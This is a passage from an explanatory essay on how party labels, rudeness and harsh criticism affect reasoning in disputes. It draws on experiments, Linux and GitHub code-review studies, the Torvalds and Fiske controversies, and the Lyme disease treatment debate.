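- In the identity version, they saw the average along with the political ideology of each of the four people behind it.

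At first, about 61 per cent of conservatives and 74 per cent of liberals correctly forecast a decline. People who revised alone improved by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* that 88 per cent of Republicans and 86 per cent of Democrats in the anonymous networks ended up with the right answer, so the gap between the parties closed. Centola told Sloane that these improvements "vanished completely" when the logos were on screen.

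This result, striking for such a small change to the screen, would matter a great deal for technical disputes if it held generally, but the supplementary analyses make it look less secure. Guilbeault and colleagues also measured how far each forecast was from NASA's projection. The next table shows how much the average error fell between the first answer and the last, in millions of square kilometres of ice.

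| | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Revised alone | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Anonymous network | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Network with party logos | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Network with ideologies shown | 0.57 | 0.58 |

By this measure, conservatives improved equally in all three kinds of network, and liberals improved most when they could see each other's politics. One unusual group lowered the liberals' average in the anonymous networks, but even the median there, 0.35, was lower than the averages in the other two kinds of network.

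The two measures can disagree because the direction of a forecast changes only when it crosses the last point on the graph. Suppose that point were at 5 million square kilometres and someone revised a forecast from 6 million to 5.2 million. The true value used in the study was 4.04 million, so the error would shrink by 0.8 million, but the forecast would still show the ice growing. Party cues may have stopped people's forecasts from crossing the last point but not from moving towards it. The result for direction still matters because direction shows whether someone accepts that the ice is shrinking. But it doesn't support the claim that people who saw party cues learned nothing from each other.

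Conservatives in the anonymous networks reduced their error by more than conservatives working alone, with a *p*-value of 0.05, which is at the usual threshold for significance. For the other two kinds of network, the *p*-value was 0.12. The improvements in the three kinds of network were nearly identical, at 0.57, 0.56 and 0.57, so the different *p*-values do not show that the cues removed the benefit.

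The researchers also ran the three versions in different periods over about a year. Within each period, they randomly assigned people to work alone or join a network, but they didn't randomly assign who saw logos. The groups gave similar answers at the start, but people who signed up in different months may still have differed in other ways.

Another 677 participants saw four individual answers as well as the average, which made the task closer to a real argument. Software generated the four answers. Two were wrong in the direction typical of conservatives, and two were equally far from the last point in the correct direction. Conservatives improved to a statistically significant degree when the answers had no labels, but not when the same answers were labeled "conservative" and "liberal". Liberals improved either way. This supports the idea that labels hinder correction, although the reported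 tests don't directly compare the two conditions.

In a smaller addition to the experiment, Guilbeault and colleagues set up five networks of only conservatives, with no party cues. By the end, 71 per cent of the members had the trend right, compared with 88 per cent of conservatives in the mixed anonymous networks. Seeing liberals' forecasts seems to have helped the conservatives in the mixed networks, much as seeing Ian's patients would have helped Jill.

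The study used only one question about one graph, which the researchers chose because people were already known to misread it. They couldn't identify any lasting change in beliefs. The participants were also strangers who couldn't explain their reasons, whereas an engineer who sees a colleague's forecast can ask where it came from.

### Loyalty to a party or consistency with earlier beliefs

The usual explanation for such results is that a label reminds people whose side they are on. In *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts* (Akpan, 2018), the psychologist Dannagal Young says that people reminded of their party think as partisans first and as "thoughtful people" second. According to a stronger theory, politically motivated reasoning, careful thought makes matters worse because people use it to find fault with evidence that threatens their group.

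Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, point out a weakness in the evidence for this theory. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to doubt that humans cause climate change, so Republicans who reject an argument for it may be protecting their party, or the argument may simply conflict with what they already believe. Most earlier studies hadn't measured people's beliefs separately from their party. The two were only moderately correlated (0.34 in one of the 2023 paper's samples and 0.44 in another), and most Republicans in both samples accepted human-caused climate change.

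Bago and colleagues gave Americans six arguments about climate change, three for human causes and three against, with no mention of parties or policies. Half the participants had unlimited time. The others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while they read, which made careful thought difficult. If people reason to defend their party, those with time to think should have been more divided along party lines.

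With time to think, people moved further apart along the lines of their earlier beliefs. Those who accepted human-caused climate change agreed less with the arguments against it, by about 8 points in each of two studies. Those who doubted it agreed with those arguments more, by 13 points in one study and 10 in the other. Among Republicans alone, those who accepted human causes agreed with the arguments about 6 points less, and those who doubted them agreed about 14 points more. Once the researchers had accounted for earlier beliefs, party made no detectable difference to the effect of having time to think.

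Extra thinking time had no clear effect for arguments in favour of human causes. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had heard these arguments before and already made up their minds about them. They asked another 4,733 people how familiar each argument was, and found that extra thinking time strengthened the influence of earlier beliefs most when an argument was unfamiliar.

Checking a new claim against what one already believes can be reasonable, because a stranger's argument that contradicts most of what someone knows about a subject may well be mistaken. But this method gives bad results when the earlier beliefs are bad, and in these studies careful thought moved doubters further from the scientific consensus. Tomas could spend an afternoon considering the payments team's theory in good faith and end up more sure that it was wrong.

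Republicans and Democrats with the same beliefs about climate change still rated the arguments somewhat differently. The difference was clear in one study and at the edge of statistical significance in the other. Party may also have shaped those earlier beliefs, for example through the news people follow. Bago and colleagues conclude that giving people accurate information may do more good in the long run than making party less visible. But they never varied whether party was visible, so the experiment is better evidence about how people think than about whether removing labels helps.

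Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026), in *A political spectrograph*, varied the political label attached to a statement. They asked 508 people, a sample representative of the United States by age, sex, ethnicity and party, to rate 30 political statements on a 100-point slider. For some participants, each statement began with a phrase such as "A Democrat says". The researchers had expected people to mark down statements from the other party and favour those from their own. In almost every comparison, the labels made no significant difference to how much people agreed or to how liberal or conservative they judged the statement to be. An earlier sample of 296 people gave similar results.

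In this study, liberal statements were always labeled as coming from Democrats and conservative ones from Republicans, so readers could probably have guessed the speaker's party without the label. The study is therefore a fair test of whether a redundant label adds hostility, and apparently it adds little. It can't show what happens when a label changes how people take a statement either side could have made, such as a forecast of sea ice or a claim about a memory leak. "Two of the failed machines never got the change" gives no clue to its author's team, so readers learn something new from a name beside it.

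Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested whether reducing dislike between political groups helps people judge news better, as it should if labels do harm by stirring up dislike. They made people feel warmer towards the opposing party relative to their own, but this had no measurable effect on people's intentions to share true stories or false ones, or on the difference between the two. A reminder about accuracy modestly improved the choices of people who said they shared political news. Intending to share a story isn't the same as believing it, but the result makes it hard to assume that a friendlier platform team would automatically read the payments team's logs more fairly. Asking both teams what the logs show may work better than trying to make the teams friendlier.

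The evidence on labels is weaker than the evidence on accusations. Party cues may make it harder for people to learn a fact from strangers with different views, but the size of that effect depends on the measure used. People's earlier beliefs are also a strong alternative explanation for much of what looks like loyalty.

### Rudeness during skilled work

Medical researchers have tested trained professionals on tasks from their own jobs. They usually put doctors or nurses in a simulated emergency, expose some of them to rudeness, and have judges score what they do. These performance scores are a closer measure than trust ratings of whether people use the evidence in front of them.

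*The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams* (Riskin, Riskin and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known of these trials, which Arieh Riskin and others published in 2015. Twenty-four teams from Israeli neonatal intensive care units, each with one physician and two nurses, treated a simulated premature baby with a life-threatening bowel disease. During the exercise they heard recorded comments from a foreign expert who seemed to be watching live. Some teams heard neutral remarks, and others heard mildly rude ones unrelated to their performance.

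The teams exposed to rudeness were worse at diagnosing the problem and carrying out the treatment. Their members also shared less information, which was associated with poorer diagnosis, and gave and sought less help, which was associated with poorer performance of procedures. This is the main evidence for the idea that rudeness does harm by making people withdraw from each other. But the researchers only observed sharing and helping and didn't control them, so rudeness could instead have distracted everyone, separately reducing sharing and worsening treatment.

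A later trial by the same group replaced the expert with a rude mother. The actor playing her said the family should have gone to a better hospital that didn't practise "third-world medicine". Townsley, Li-Wang and Katta (2023), in *When Patient Rudeness Impacts Care*, report that rudeness accounted for 39 per cent of the variation between teams in a general score for treatment. In a comparison of two groups of equal size, that would mean a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, roughly two and a half times the largest effect among Barnes and colleagues' readers.

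An effect that large from one unpleasant remark is somewhat suspicious. Small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large difference can be distinguished from chance variation. With twelve teams on each side, for instance, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations.

Small samples also limit what one can conclude from a trial that finds no effect. In 2022 Riskin and colleagues had three paediatricians review the videos of the original 24 teams. They looked for signs that team members were suppressing doubts to agree, and for signs that they disagreed too much to reach a decision. Rudeness had no detectable effect on either. It may not have changed how the teams reached decisions, or 24 teams may have been too few to reveal a moderate change.

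*Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice* (Fryburg, 2023) summarises an experiment by Katz and colleagues on anaesthesia residents, who are doctors training in the specialty. The residents were tested during a simulated operation in which the patient began to bleed internally. The surgeon was polite with one group, but with the other he was rude to the nurses, though not to the residents. Of the residents who worked with the polite surgeon, 91 per cent passed the assessment, compared with 64 per cent of those who worked with the rude one.

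Most of the residents who failed had not recognised the bleeding or had not responded to it properly. Those in the rude surgeon's group were less likely to reduce the anaesthetic, put in another intravenous line or order blood. They also showed much less interest in talking to the surgeon, who was best placed to see where the blood was coming from.

Afterwards, the residents in the rude surgeon's group thought they had done well. Much of the research on conflict in teams relies on members' own reports, so it can't capture harm to their work that they didn't notice. The residents were only bystanders, so an engineer who feels calm while reading an ugly thread between two colleagues may also be more affected than she realizes.

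In a randomised trial of resuscitation that Townsley and colleagues describe, 66 per cent of nurses exposed to incivility made a major error. Their review doesn't give the rate among nurses who weren't exposed to it, so we can't tell from this figure whether incivility increased errors.

### How rudeness might affect reasoning

Researchers' most common explanation is lost attention. Someone working out why the surgeon is angry, or how to reply to the rude expert, has less attention left for the patient. Fryburg reports an experiment by Woolum and colleagues in which dental students overheard a lab manager being rude or pleasant before doing a surgical task. Those who overheard the rude exchange made more errors, but only if it had left them mentally drained.

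Another proposal is that negative emotions narrow people's thinking. In a series of studies by Cooper and colleagues, also covered in Fryburg's review, trainees who had witnessed rudeness stayed fixed on a wrong diagnosis for longer. This is probably the finding most relevant to technical disagreement, because it concerns people's willingness to give up a mistaken explanation. An engineer who has just read an insult might hold on to the first cause she thought of, even if the insult was aimed at someone else.

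Time pressure could account for much of this. An anaesthetist has minutes to find a haemorrhage, but after an insult Ines can wait until morning to reread the logs. Mamede and colleagues reduced this pressure in an experiment by giving doctors written descriptions of patients. Some patients behaved neutrally, while others were difficult, for example by questioning the doctor's competence. The doctors diagnosed the difficult patients less accurately. The researchers concluded that dealing with the behaviour had used up mental resources that the doctors needed for the clinical findings. Engineers do a similar task when they read an incident report and work out the cause, so the experiment is some evidence that hostile content can interfere with written analysis.

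Lost attention presumably returns as people calm down. Reluctance to share information or ask for help could last much longer, because people can avoid a colleague for years. The harm from the rude mother seemed to persist until the end of the day, and Townsley and colleagues cite a study in which nurses shared less information with other professionals in the 24 hours after an incident of rudeness. However, real incidents may cluster on bad days, when understaffing or a difficult patient could cause both the rudeness and the reduced sharing.

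The trial with the rude mother also tested two ways of protecting teams. One group spent 20 minutes beforehand on a computer exercise that trained them to interpret emotional expressions less negatively, which prevented most of the harm for the rest of the day. Another group did a narrative exercise after the rude remarks, which had no significant effect. These results suggest that part of the damage depends on how threatening people find the remark, which would help explain why the same blunt message can upset one engineer but not another.

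Few researchers have checked whether such protection works on a real ward. Lama, Nwamu and Kim (2025), in *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, reviewed 17 studies of programmes against incivility, eight of which found a statistically significant fall in perceived incivility. Nurses who perceive less rudeness may also catch more errors, but this finding doesn't establish that they do.

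The medical trials used rudeness unrelated to the quality of the work to isolate its effect. In a technical dispute, an insult usually accompanies an objection, and the objection may be right. The rude message about the rollout list might distract a team and still help it find the cause sooner than if nobody had sent it. To measure that trade-off, an experimenter would have to give specialists the same correct criticism in polite and insulting forms and compare how many changed their minds in response to each.

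## Harshness in code review and scientific criticism

Programmers on public projects criticise each other's work in writing, and anyone can read the archives years later. Researchers can therefore study specialists arguing about work they care about, which they can't do in experiments with simulated emergencies or invented foot powders. But they can't randomly assign who receives an insult, as an experimenter could.

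### Rejected patches on the Linux kernel mailing list

Someone who wants to change the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, emails a patch (a set of proposed code edits) to a public mailing list. There the maintainers, trusted developers who each look after part of the kernel, accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, examined discussions of rejected patches because they expected the most conflict there. They drew a random sample of discussions from January 2018 to March 2019 and removed those in which maintainers had accepted the patch, which left 262 threads with 1,545 emails.

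One researcher read the emails and labelled each sentence that conveyed a mood. Seven of the 16 labels counted as uncivil: bitter frustration, impatience, irony, mocking, name calling, threats and vulgarity. An email counted as uncivil if it had at least one such sentence. By this rule, 112 emails (7 per cent) were uncivil, 56 (4 per cent) had some other tone, such as humility, and 1,377 (89 per cent) only discussed the code.

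The researchers counted even "Did you actually test this?" as uncivil, so the rate of heated rhetoric, meaning insult or contempt, was probably below 7 per cent. Tone is also hard for outsiders to judge. At a conference session, the researchers showed about 20 developers an email that two automated tools had rated as negative. Half of them called it civil and 30 per cent uncivil. The man who had received it was in the room and explained that the sender was a colleague of 20 years who wasn't a native English speaker.

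Maintainers wrote 86 of the 112 uncivil emails. Their most common triggers were a solution they thought wrong (72 sentences), a breach of the community's conventions (56) and poor code (40). Developers mostly reacted to the feedback itself, to conventions they found pointless or hadn't heard of, and to being misunderstood. Of the 58 people who sent uncivil emails, 54 also sent emails that were not uncivil.

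After an uncivil email from a maintainer, the developer dropped the discussion in 24 cases, made the requested changes in 19, and replied with civil discussion or a technical explanation in 27. Ten developers were uncivil in return. So just over half of these emails got a normal working response, although Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some developers gave in because maintainers have the power to refuse their code. When developers were uncivil, maintainers stopped reviewing in 6 of 26 cases and escalated in 5.

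The 24 silences are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't count how often developers give up after a polite rejection. But incivility may cut technical discussion short. Ferreira and colleagues note that many threads with incivility had no argument because the other person stopped replying, and the project may have needed some of those arguments. Only 27 threads contained an argument in which two people disagreed and both gave reasons. About 17 per cent of the emails in those threads were uncivil, compared with 4 per cent elsewhere. The researchers call this association very weak, which seems too dismissive of a fourfold difference.

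### Discussions that GitHub projects locked as "too heated"

GitHub, which hosts code for many projects, lets maintainers lock a discussion and give a reason, such as "too heated". Several researchers had used discussions with this label as a sample of hostile ones. In *How heated is it?*, Ferreira, Adams and Cheng (2022) checked whether the label was reliable by reading all 205 discussions that 79 projects had locked for that reason.

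Only 486 of the 5,511 comments (9 per cent) were uncivil, and a third of the discussions contained no incivility. Maintainers cited bad behaviour as the reason in 52 cases. In others they said that the thread was off-topic, that they had decided not to fix the problem, or that they were tired of people asking when a feature would be ready. The label therefore partly reflects how patient the maintainers were. It can also cover abuse that the researchers could not see, because maintainers had already removed some offensive comments from view.

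Most of the disputes were about ordinary technical matters. Problems in the source code accounted for 38 per cent and the user interface for 17 per cent, while 7 per cent concerned renaming, including proposals to replace terms such as "master" and "whitelist" because of their racial associations. In 64 per cent of the discussions with any incivility, it appeared only after the opening post and the first reply.

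That pattern gives some hope of stepping in early, and researchers have recently tried to do so with software. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Damevski (2025) tries to forecast when a GitHub conversation will derail. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) combines human judgement with a language model to label far more comments than people could read. In *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026) present ToxiShield, which flags toxic review comments and suggests civil alternatives. Three older tools that Ferreira and colleagues tried on the Linux emails missed between 77 and 91 per cent of the negative sentences, a group that included the uncivil ones.

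### Pushback in code review at Google

Inside a company, researchers can read a review and also ask people how it felt. To study "pushback", Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020) interviewed 14 developers at Google, then sent a survey to 2,500 and received 1,317 replies. Murphy-Hill (2022), in *Using research to make code review more equitable*, defines pushback as the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change.

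Egelman and colleagues reported that pushback was relatively rare but had bad consequences. They tried to detect it from records of how many rounds a review took and how much time the author and reviewers spent on it. These measures caught most of the reviews that had felt like pushback, but they also flagged many that hadn't, because reviews are often long and demanding without any pushback.

At Google, women had 21 per cent higher odds of facing pushback in code review than men, and Black developers had 54 per cent higher odds than white developers, according to the press report *Google looks to reduce pushback bias in developers software code review*. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, estimate that the excess pushback takes up over 1,000 engineer hours a day at Google. The press report puts this at about 4 per cent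 of the time engineers spend responding to reviewers.

Vagueness may be a more common problem than rudeness. *Destructive criticism in code review* reports a survey of 93 software practitioners. More than half had received negative feedback in the past year that didn't say what was wrong, and nearly a quarter had received inconsiderate feedback. When asked to imagine receiving destructive criticism, women said they would be less motivated than men to keep working with the person who gave it.

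### When disagreement about the work helps a team

Yuan and colleagues found that team performance had a correlation of −.09 with task conflict and −.28 with relationship conflict. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so task conflict is tied to less than 1 per cent of the differences in performance between teams, and relationship conflict to about 8 per cent.

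*The Myth of Productive Conflict*, UIC Business's summary of the same analysis, concludes that all forms of conflict undermine teams. That conclusion is too strong for task conflict, because the average correlation is tiny and Yuan and colleagues themselves estimated that the correlation is positive in some settings.

In *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) analysed 116 studies covering 8,880 groups to find where task conflict was associated with better results. They found this in top management teams and where task conflict was less entangled with relationship conflict. The relationship was also more favourable when researchers measured financial performance or decision quality rather than overall performance. Decision quality is the closest of these measures to whether a group gets a technical question right, so disagreement may do more good in technical disputes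 than the overall averages suggest.

De Dreu and Weingart describe one reason the benefit might disappear as an argument heats up. A little conflict makes people process information more carefully, but intense conflict takes up the attention they need for thinking. They cite experiments by Carnevale and Probst in which people who merely expected a hostile negotiation thought less flexibly and creatively. If this is right, an engineer who expects a hostile reply may reason worse about a bug.

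### Linus Torvalds's defence of blunt review

The best-known defence of harsh review comes from Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what goes into the kernel. In July 2013 he told Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, that he might need to learn to shout at people, because developers were letting bugs through. Sarah Sharp, a kernel developer at Intel, objected, writing, "You are in a position of power. Stop verbally abusing your developers" (The Register, 2013).

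In his reply, Torvalds (2013) argued that people don't notice subtlety online, and that vagueness can be cruel. He had sometimes failed to make clear that he disliked an approach, and developers had rebuilt large pieces of work that he then refused. In another message that day, he said that demands for "professional" behaviour produce fake politeness and backstabbing. The next day, he added that anger is information, because maintainers who depend on each other need to know how strongly someone feels. He conceded that he wasn't proud of an email in which he told one developer to shut up, in capitals and with an obscenity.

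Ingo Molnar, another kernel developer, took the argument further in a message that dlang copied to the news site LWN (*Ingo posted a very interesting message on this thread*, 2013). Molnar said that open conflict helps people cooperate, while hidden conflict lasts longer and does more damage. He cited a 1991 study in which successful string quartets accepted conflict and less successful ones avoided it. Readers replied under the post that he had confused conflict with insult, and nothing in the summary he quoted suggests that the successful quartets insulted each other.

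One of those readers rewrote Torvalds's line "No way will I pull this kind of crap" as a flat statement that he would never accept code that handled hardware interrupts outside the kernel. The new version is just as final, and clearer about what he was refusing. A second reader pointed out that the original email had also explained why the design would lock up some machines, so Torvalds could have cut the insult without losing his reasons.

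The defenders had better arguments than Molnar's argument about quartets. One had maintained bad code that got in because everybody was too polite to stop it. Another responded to the suggestion that Torvalds could just refuse a patch by saying that most of a submission may be useful, so refusing it is too crude, and that a public reprimand teaches everyone who reads it. A third thought that in a community used to swearing, a quiet "you really disappointed me" would sound like the end of a working relationship. These are reasons to be explicit and to learn how a particular group talks, but they don't show that calling somebody stupid leads him to write better code.

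One reader thought the big problem was unexplained criticism rather than harsh language. Ferreira and colleagues describe a study by Huang and others that is consistent with this view. The study compared ways of handling conflict, including clearing up misunderstandings and offering encouragement, and found that only suggesting a concrete technical alternative reduced the harm.

Five years later, in *Linux 4.19-rc4 released, an apology, and a maintainership note* (2018), Torvalds called his "flippant attacks" unprofessional and uncalled for, especially when he had made them personal. He apologised to people he had hurt and "possibly drove away from kernel development entirely", handed that release to Kroah-Hartman and took a break to get help. The project adopted a new code of conduct at the same time. Steigerwald (2018) replied that many of the rude emails had been about code, and that he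 had little objection to swearing at code. Woods (2018) quoted a description of such codes as tools that "the incompetent" use to take over projects, which attributes a motive to the other side without addressing its reasons.

The apology is evidence that Torvalds had misjudged how his emails affected people. He didn't say that shouting had failed to improve patches, and the Linux emails can't show whether it had. Ferreira and colleagues chose their study period partly because it included Torvalds's break and the new code of conduct, but they didn't compare the months before the apology with the months after.

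### Susan Fiske and psychology's critics

In psychology, a powerful person complained about harsh criticism. From about 2011, researchers who repeated well-known experiments often failed to get the original results, and much of the criticism that followed appeared on blogs and social media. In September 2016, a draft column by Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, began to circulate. According to Discover, Fiske wrote of "unfiltered trash-talk", "self-appointed data police" and "methodological terrorism". She wanted critics to work mostly in private, through peer review, or at least in moderated exchanges.

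Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, made the fullest reply to Fiske in *What has happened down here is the winds have changed* (2016). He objected that she didn't name any terrorists or describe a specific attack, so readers couldn't judge whether her complaint was fair. He wrote that finding a bug in someone's code makes you a collaborator. He also said that journals often resist publishing corrections, which leaves blogs as the only practical place for them. He asked readers to think of careful young researchers who had lost jobs to people with flashier, weaker results.

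His main example was a 2005 paper that Fiske wrote with two colleagues. Nick Brown, a critic of the field's statistics, had recalculated two of the paper's *t* statistics, which measure how large a difference is compared with the noise in the data. A value of about 2 is the usual minimum for a publishable result. The paper gave 5.03 and 11.14, but the correct values were 1.8 and 3.3, so one of the results no longer met that minimum. The authors answered that the corrections didn't change their conclusion.

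Others disputed the complaint itself. Yarkoni (2016) titled his answer *There is no "tone" problem in psychology*. *A new front in the statistics wars?* (2016) called the comparison with terrorism reprehensible, but also discussed the statistician Jeff Leek's plea for more sympathy with the pressures researchers face.

Gelman severely criticized the work in his post, but he also speculated about Fiske's motives, comparing her to someone who talks up a failing company because they own stock in it. Barnes and colleagues found that calm remarks of this kind could lower support for a claim. Gelman also admits that he took the title of a critical paper, *False-Positive Psychology*, as a joke at the expense of a subfield called positive psychology, until one of the paper's authors told him that they had intended no pun. He was a sympathetic reader and still saw mockery where there was none, so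 a worried target could surely make the same mistake.

### Whether complaints about tone protect weak work

Gelman's side of this dispute suggests a general objection that complaints about tone protect powerful people and weak research. The objection has some force against Fiske's column. *Uncommon Ground* (2016) cites a ranking of her as the 22nd most eminent psychologist of the modern era, and senior people had the most influence in the private channels she preferred. A commenter under Gelman's post quoted a grant reviewer who warned a young political scientist that criticising an eminent colleague would hurt his career. Nobody could verify the quotation, but people can at least reply publicly to a public blog post.

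The objection doesn't fit Linux well. Sharp was criticising a man with more power, and most of the uncivil emails in Ferreira's sample came from maintainers. Sharp had also linked to particular messages, so anyone could read them and judge whether the criticism was exaggerated. Fiske didn't name the attackers she described, so readers couldn't check her account, and careful critics could reasonably feel that she meant them.

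Even in psychology, it's uncertain how much the complaint about tone protected work from criticism. Fiske and her co-authors defended the 2005 paper by saying that the errors didn't matter, which is a weak scientific argument but not one about tone. The critics also kept publishing. The danger is easier to see in a field where moderators can delete whatever they consider uncivil, because whoever decides what counts as uncivil also influences which errors people hear about.

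One way to separate severity from contempt is to remove the contempt from a message and see what remains. "The correct value is 1.8, so this result fails" would stay the same, however much it hurts, while nothing would remain of an order to shut up. Requiring critics to discuss only the work would be too strict, though. One of the LWN readers offered this as an acceptable rebuke: "I'm seeing the same set of mistakes in many pieces of code from you". It's about the person and it's unwelcome, but the recipient can check it against his own patches, which he can't do with a claim that he is an idiot or that he holds his view because his reputation depends on it.

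### Bad patches and missing people

The Linux figures don't show that harsh review drives patches away. Poor patches cause both harsh words and rejection, and maintainers were most often provoked by flaws in what developers had sent. Ferreira and colleagues also sampled only rejected patches, so their data can't show whether a rude review makes rejection more likely, let alone whether it leads to better code.

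The people most affected by harshness may not be in the records. In the conference survey, 17 of 22 participants said that incivility leads contributors to leave, but all the participants had stayed. Google's survey had the same gap because it reached only current employees. When a developer stops answering, the archive doesn't show whether she lost interest in the patch, moved the discussion to private email or gave up on Linux. It also wouldn't show the hidden conflict that Molnar feared, so a project whose public messages became more polite might only have moved its quarrels out of public view.

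An experiment inside a working project could address the first of these problems. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues ran a field experiment at Google that hid authors' names from reviewers (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*). A project could test tone similarly by switching on a tool like ToxiShield for a random half of its reviews, then comparing how many bugs reached users and how many contributors remained a year later. This experiment would still miss people who read the mailing list and decided never to post.

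## Two divided fields: Lyme disease and AI risk

Most of the quarrels over Linux patches and psychology's statistics involved a few people at a time. In the disputes over Lyme disease and the risks of artificial intelligence, opposing groups of experts have come to distrust each other. Randomised trials bear directly on part of the Lyme dispute, whereas people arguing about AI often disagree about things that haven't happened yet.

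### Two questions about Lyme disease

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection that people catch from ticks. The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified it in the mid-1970s, when hundreds of people in and around Lyme, Connecticut, had joint pain, extreme fatigue and "brain fog". Antibiotics kill the bacterium, and one course often makes a drastic difference. Steere later began to worry that doctors were using Lyme as a catch-all for symptoms they couldn't explain and prescribing harmful courses of antibiotics to people who didn't need them. By the 1990s, angry Lyme patients were sending him death threats, as O'Connor and Weatherall recount.

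The "Lyme Wars" that followed are about whether the bacterium can survive a short course of antibiotics and go on making people ill, and whether long courses help people who still have symptoms. The first answer could be yes and the second no, because the bacterium might survive in a form that long treatment can't reach either. A trial that found no benefit from long treatment therefore wouldn't prove that the infection had gone.

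Patients who believe they are still infected, and the "Lyme-literate" physicians who treat them, call the condition "chronic Lyme disease". Most physicians think these patients have lasting damage from a past infection, or another poorly understood illness such as fibromyalgia. Researchers use "post-treatment Lyme disease syndrome" for symptoms that persist after a documented and properly treated infection. In *Evidence-domain translation in the Lyme disease controversy over persistent post-treatment symptoms*, Susnjak, Brehme and colleagues (2026) point out that people use "chronic Lyme disease" much more loosely, sometimes for undiagnosed infections or infections other than Lyme. Two doctors arguing about chronic Lyme can therefore have different patients in mind.

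The choice of definition makes an enormous difference to the numbers. For *Post-Treatment Lyme Disease Syndrome in Six European Countries*, published in 2026, researchers assessed 242 patients who had finished their antibiotics and whose original symptoms had cleared up or stabilised. About ten months after diagnosis, the count looked like this:

| Condition, each added to the one above | Patients |
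|---|---|
| Reported any ongoing symptom | 181 |
| Had fatigue, muscle or joint pain, or cognitive problems | 99 |
| Had had them for at least six months | 52 |
| Scored beyond the cut-off on at least one questionnaire | 22 |
| Met the full criteria for the syndrome | 8 |

A patient advocate could quote the 181 and a sceptic could quote the 8, and both would be quoting the same research accurately. Neither number shows how many people would have felt this way without Lyme disease. Susnjak and colleagues cite a study in which lasting symptoms were more common among 1,084 treated patients than in comparison groups, although many people in those groups had them too.

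### What the trials found

*Cutaneous Lyme borreliosis*, a 2017 guideline from the German Dermatology Society, describes the PLEASE trial, published in 2016, which was the most informative kind of test of whether longer antibiotic treatment helps. All 280 patients had persistent symptoms and first received an intravenous antibiotic for two weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned them to another twelve weeks of treatment with doxycycline, clarithromycin and hydroxychloroquine, or a placebo. Quality of life improved about equally in all three groups but remained below that of the general population.

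A doctor who saw only the patients on doxycycline would have watched them get better and could easily have credited the drug. Lyme-literate physicians may therefore be reporting their experience honestly when they say long courses work. Comparison with the placebo group shows that the extra twelve weeks probably added little. But because everyone had two weeks of antibiotics first, the trial can't show whether those two weeks helped or whether people were recovering from the bad spell that led them to join.

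Other trials support the same conclusion less clearly. Some found short-term improvements or relief from a particular symptom, but Susnjak and colleagues see no consistent pattern of lasting net benefit across the trials. German neurologists wrote in the 2020 *Guidelines for diagnosis and treatment in neurology* that no study had provided reliable evidence for additional courses. A 2026 review, *Epidemiology, diagnosis and emerging therapies for Lyme disease of the Northern Hemisphere*, reports that courses of 10 to 21 days work in early disease and that little evidence supports prolonged treatment.

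The question about persistence is more open. O'Connor and Weatherall describe experiments in which macaques and other animals still tested positive after intense treatment and could reinfect ticks. Susnjak and colleagues list surviving bacteria in some patients as one possible explanation for lasting symptoms. Others include leftover bacterial fragments, an immune system that stays overactive, changes in how the nervous system handles pain, and unrelated illness. Nobody knows how much each contributes, and the mix may differ between patients.

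Each side can point to a real body of research. Susnjak and colleagues had three language models label the abstracts of 1,371 relevant publications from 2000 to 2024. Observational studies and commentaries leaned towards the post-treatment view, while case reports, animal experiments and laboratory studies leaned towards chronic infection. Randomised trials also leaned towards the post-treatment view, but only 20 trial abstracts favoured either view. The labels are rough, and two experts who had earlier sorted 150 of the abstracts by hand agreed on only 91.

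This pattern suggests that part of the dispute is about which kind of study should count. Experiments on macaques can show that the bacterium is able to survive antibiotics, but not that surviving bacteria are causing a particular woman's fatigue, or that another three months of pills would relieve it. The randomised trials are much better evidence for her decision about the pills, and they support the view of most physicians, but her doctors still can't tell her with any confidence what is making her ill.

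### Quacks and insurers

According to O'Connor and Weatherall, establishment physicians regard their Lyme-literate colleagues as quacks and give little weight to their clinical experience or published studies. Lyme-literate physicians think that Steere and his collaborators are influenced by industry and produce biased science. The 2008 documentary *Under Our Skin* and similar accounts portray doctors who doubt chronic Lyme as incompetent, or as serving insurers that don't want to pay for long treatment. O'Connor and Weatherall allow that a few people on either side may be taking industry money or cheating patients, but think that most physicians in both groups want to relieve the same suffering.

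The model's simulated doctors, Jill and Ian, represent this mutual discounting. But the Lyme case motivated the model, so it can't also be used to test the model, and nobody in this history measured how much weight a physician gave to a rival's study. The two groups could also keep disagreeing while trusting all of each other's published data, if one thinks animal experiments settle the matter and the other thinks only trials do.

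The dispute became more political in 2026. In late May the US health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a national plan for Lyme and other tick-borne diseases. Cara (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s New Lyme Plan Is More Conspiracy Than Science*, credits the plan with some solid parts, including more research funding, but objects that other parts rest on an unsupported belief that Lyme routinely causes chronic infections which ordinary antibiotics can't cure and most doctors ignore. In *The wrong cure*, an opinion article published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the physician Jake Scott argues that the plan validates a diagnosis that often isn't there. The department also announced a collaboration with the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society, according to a press release from TLab (2026), a company that welcomed the plan.

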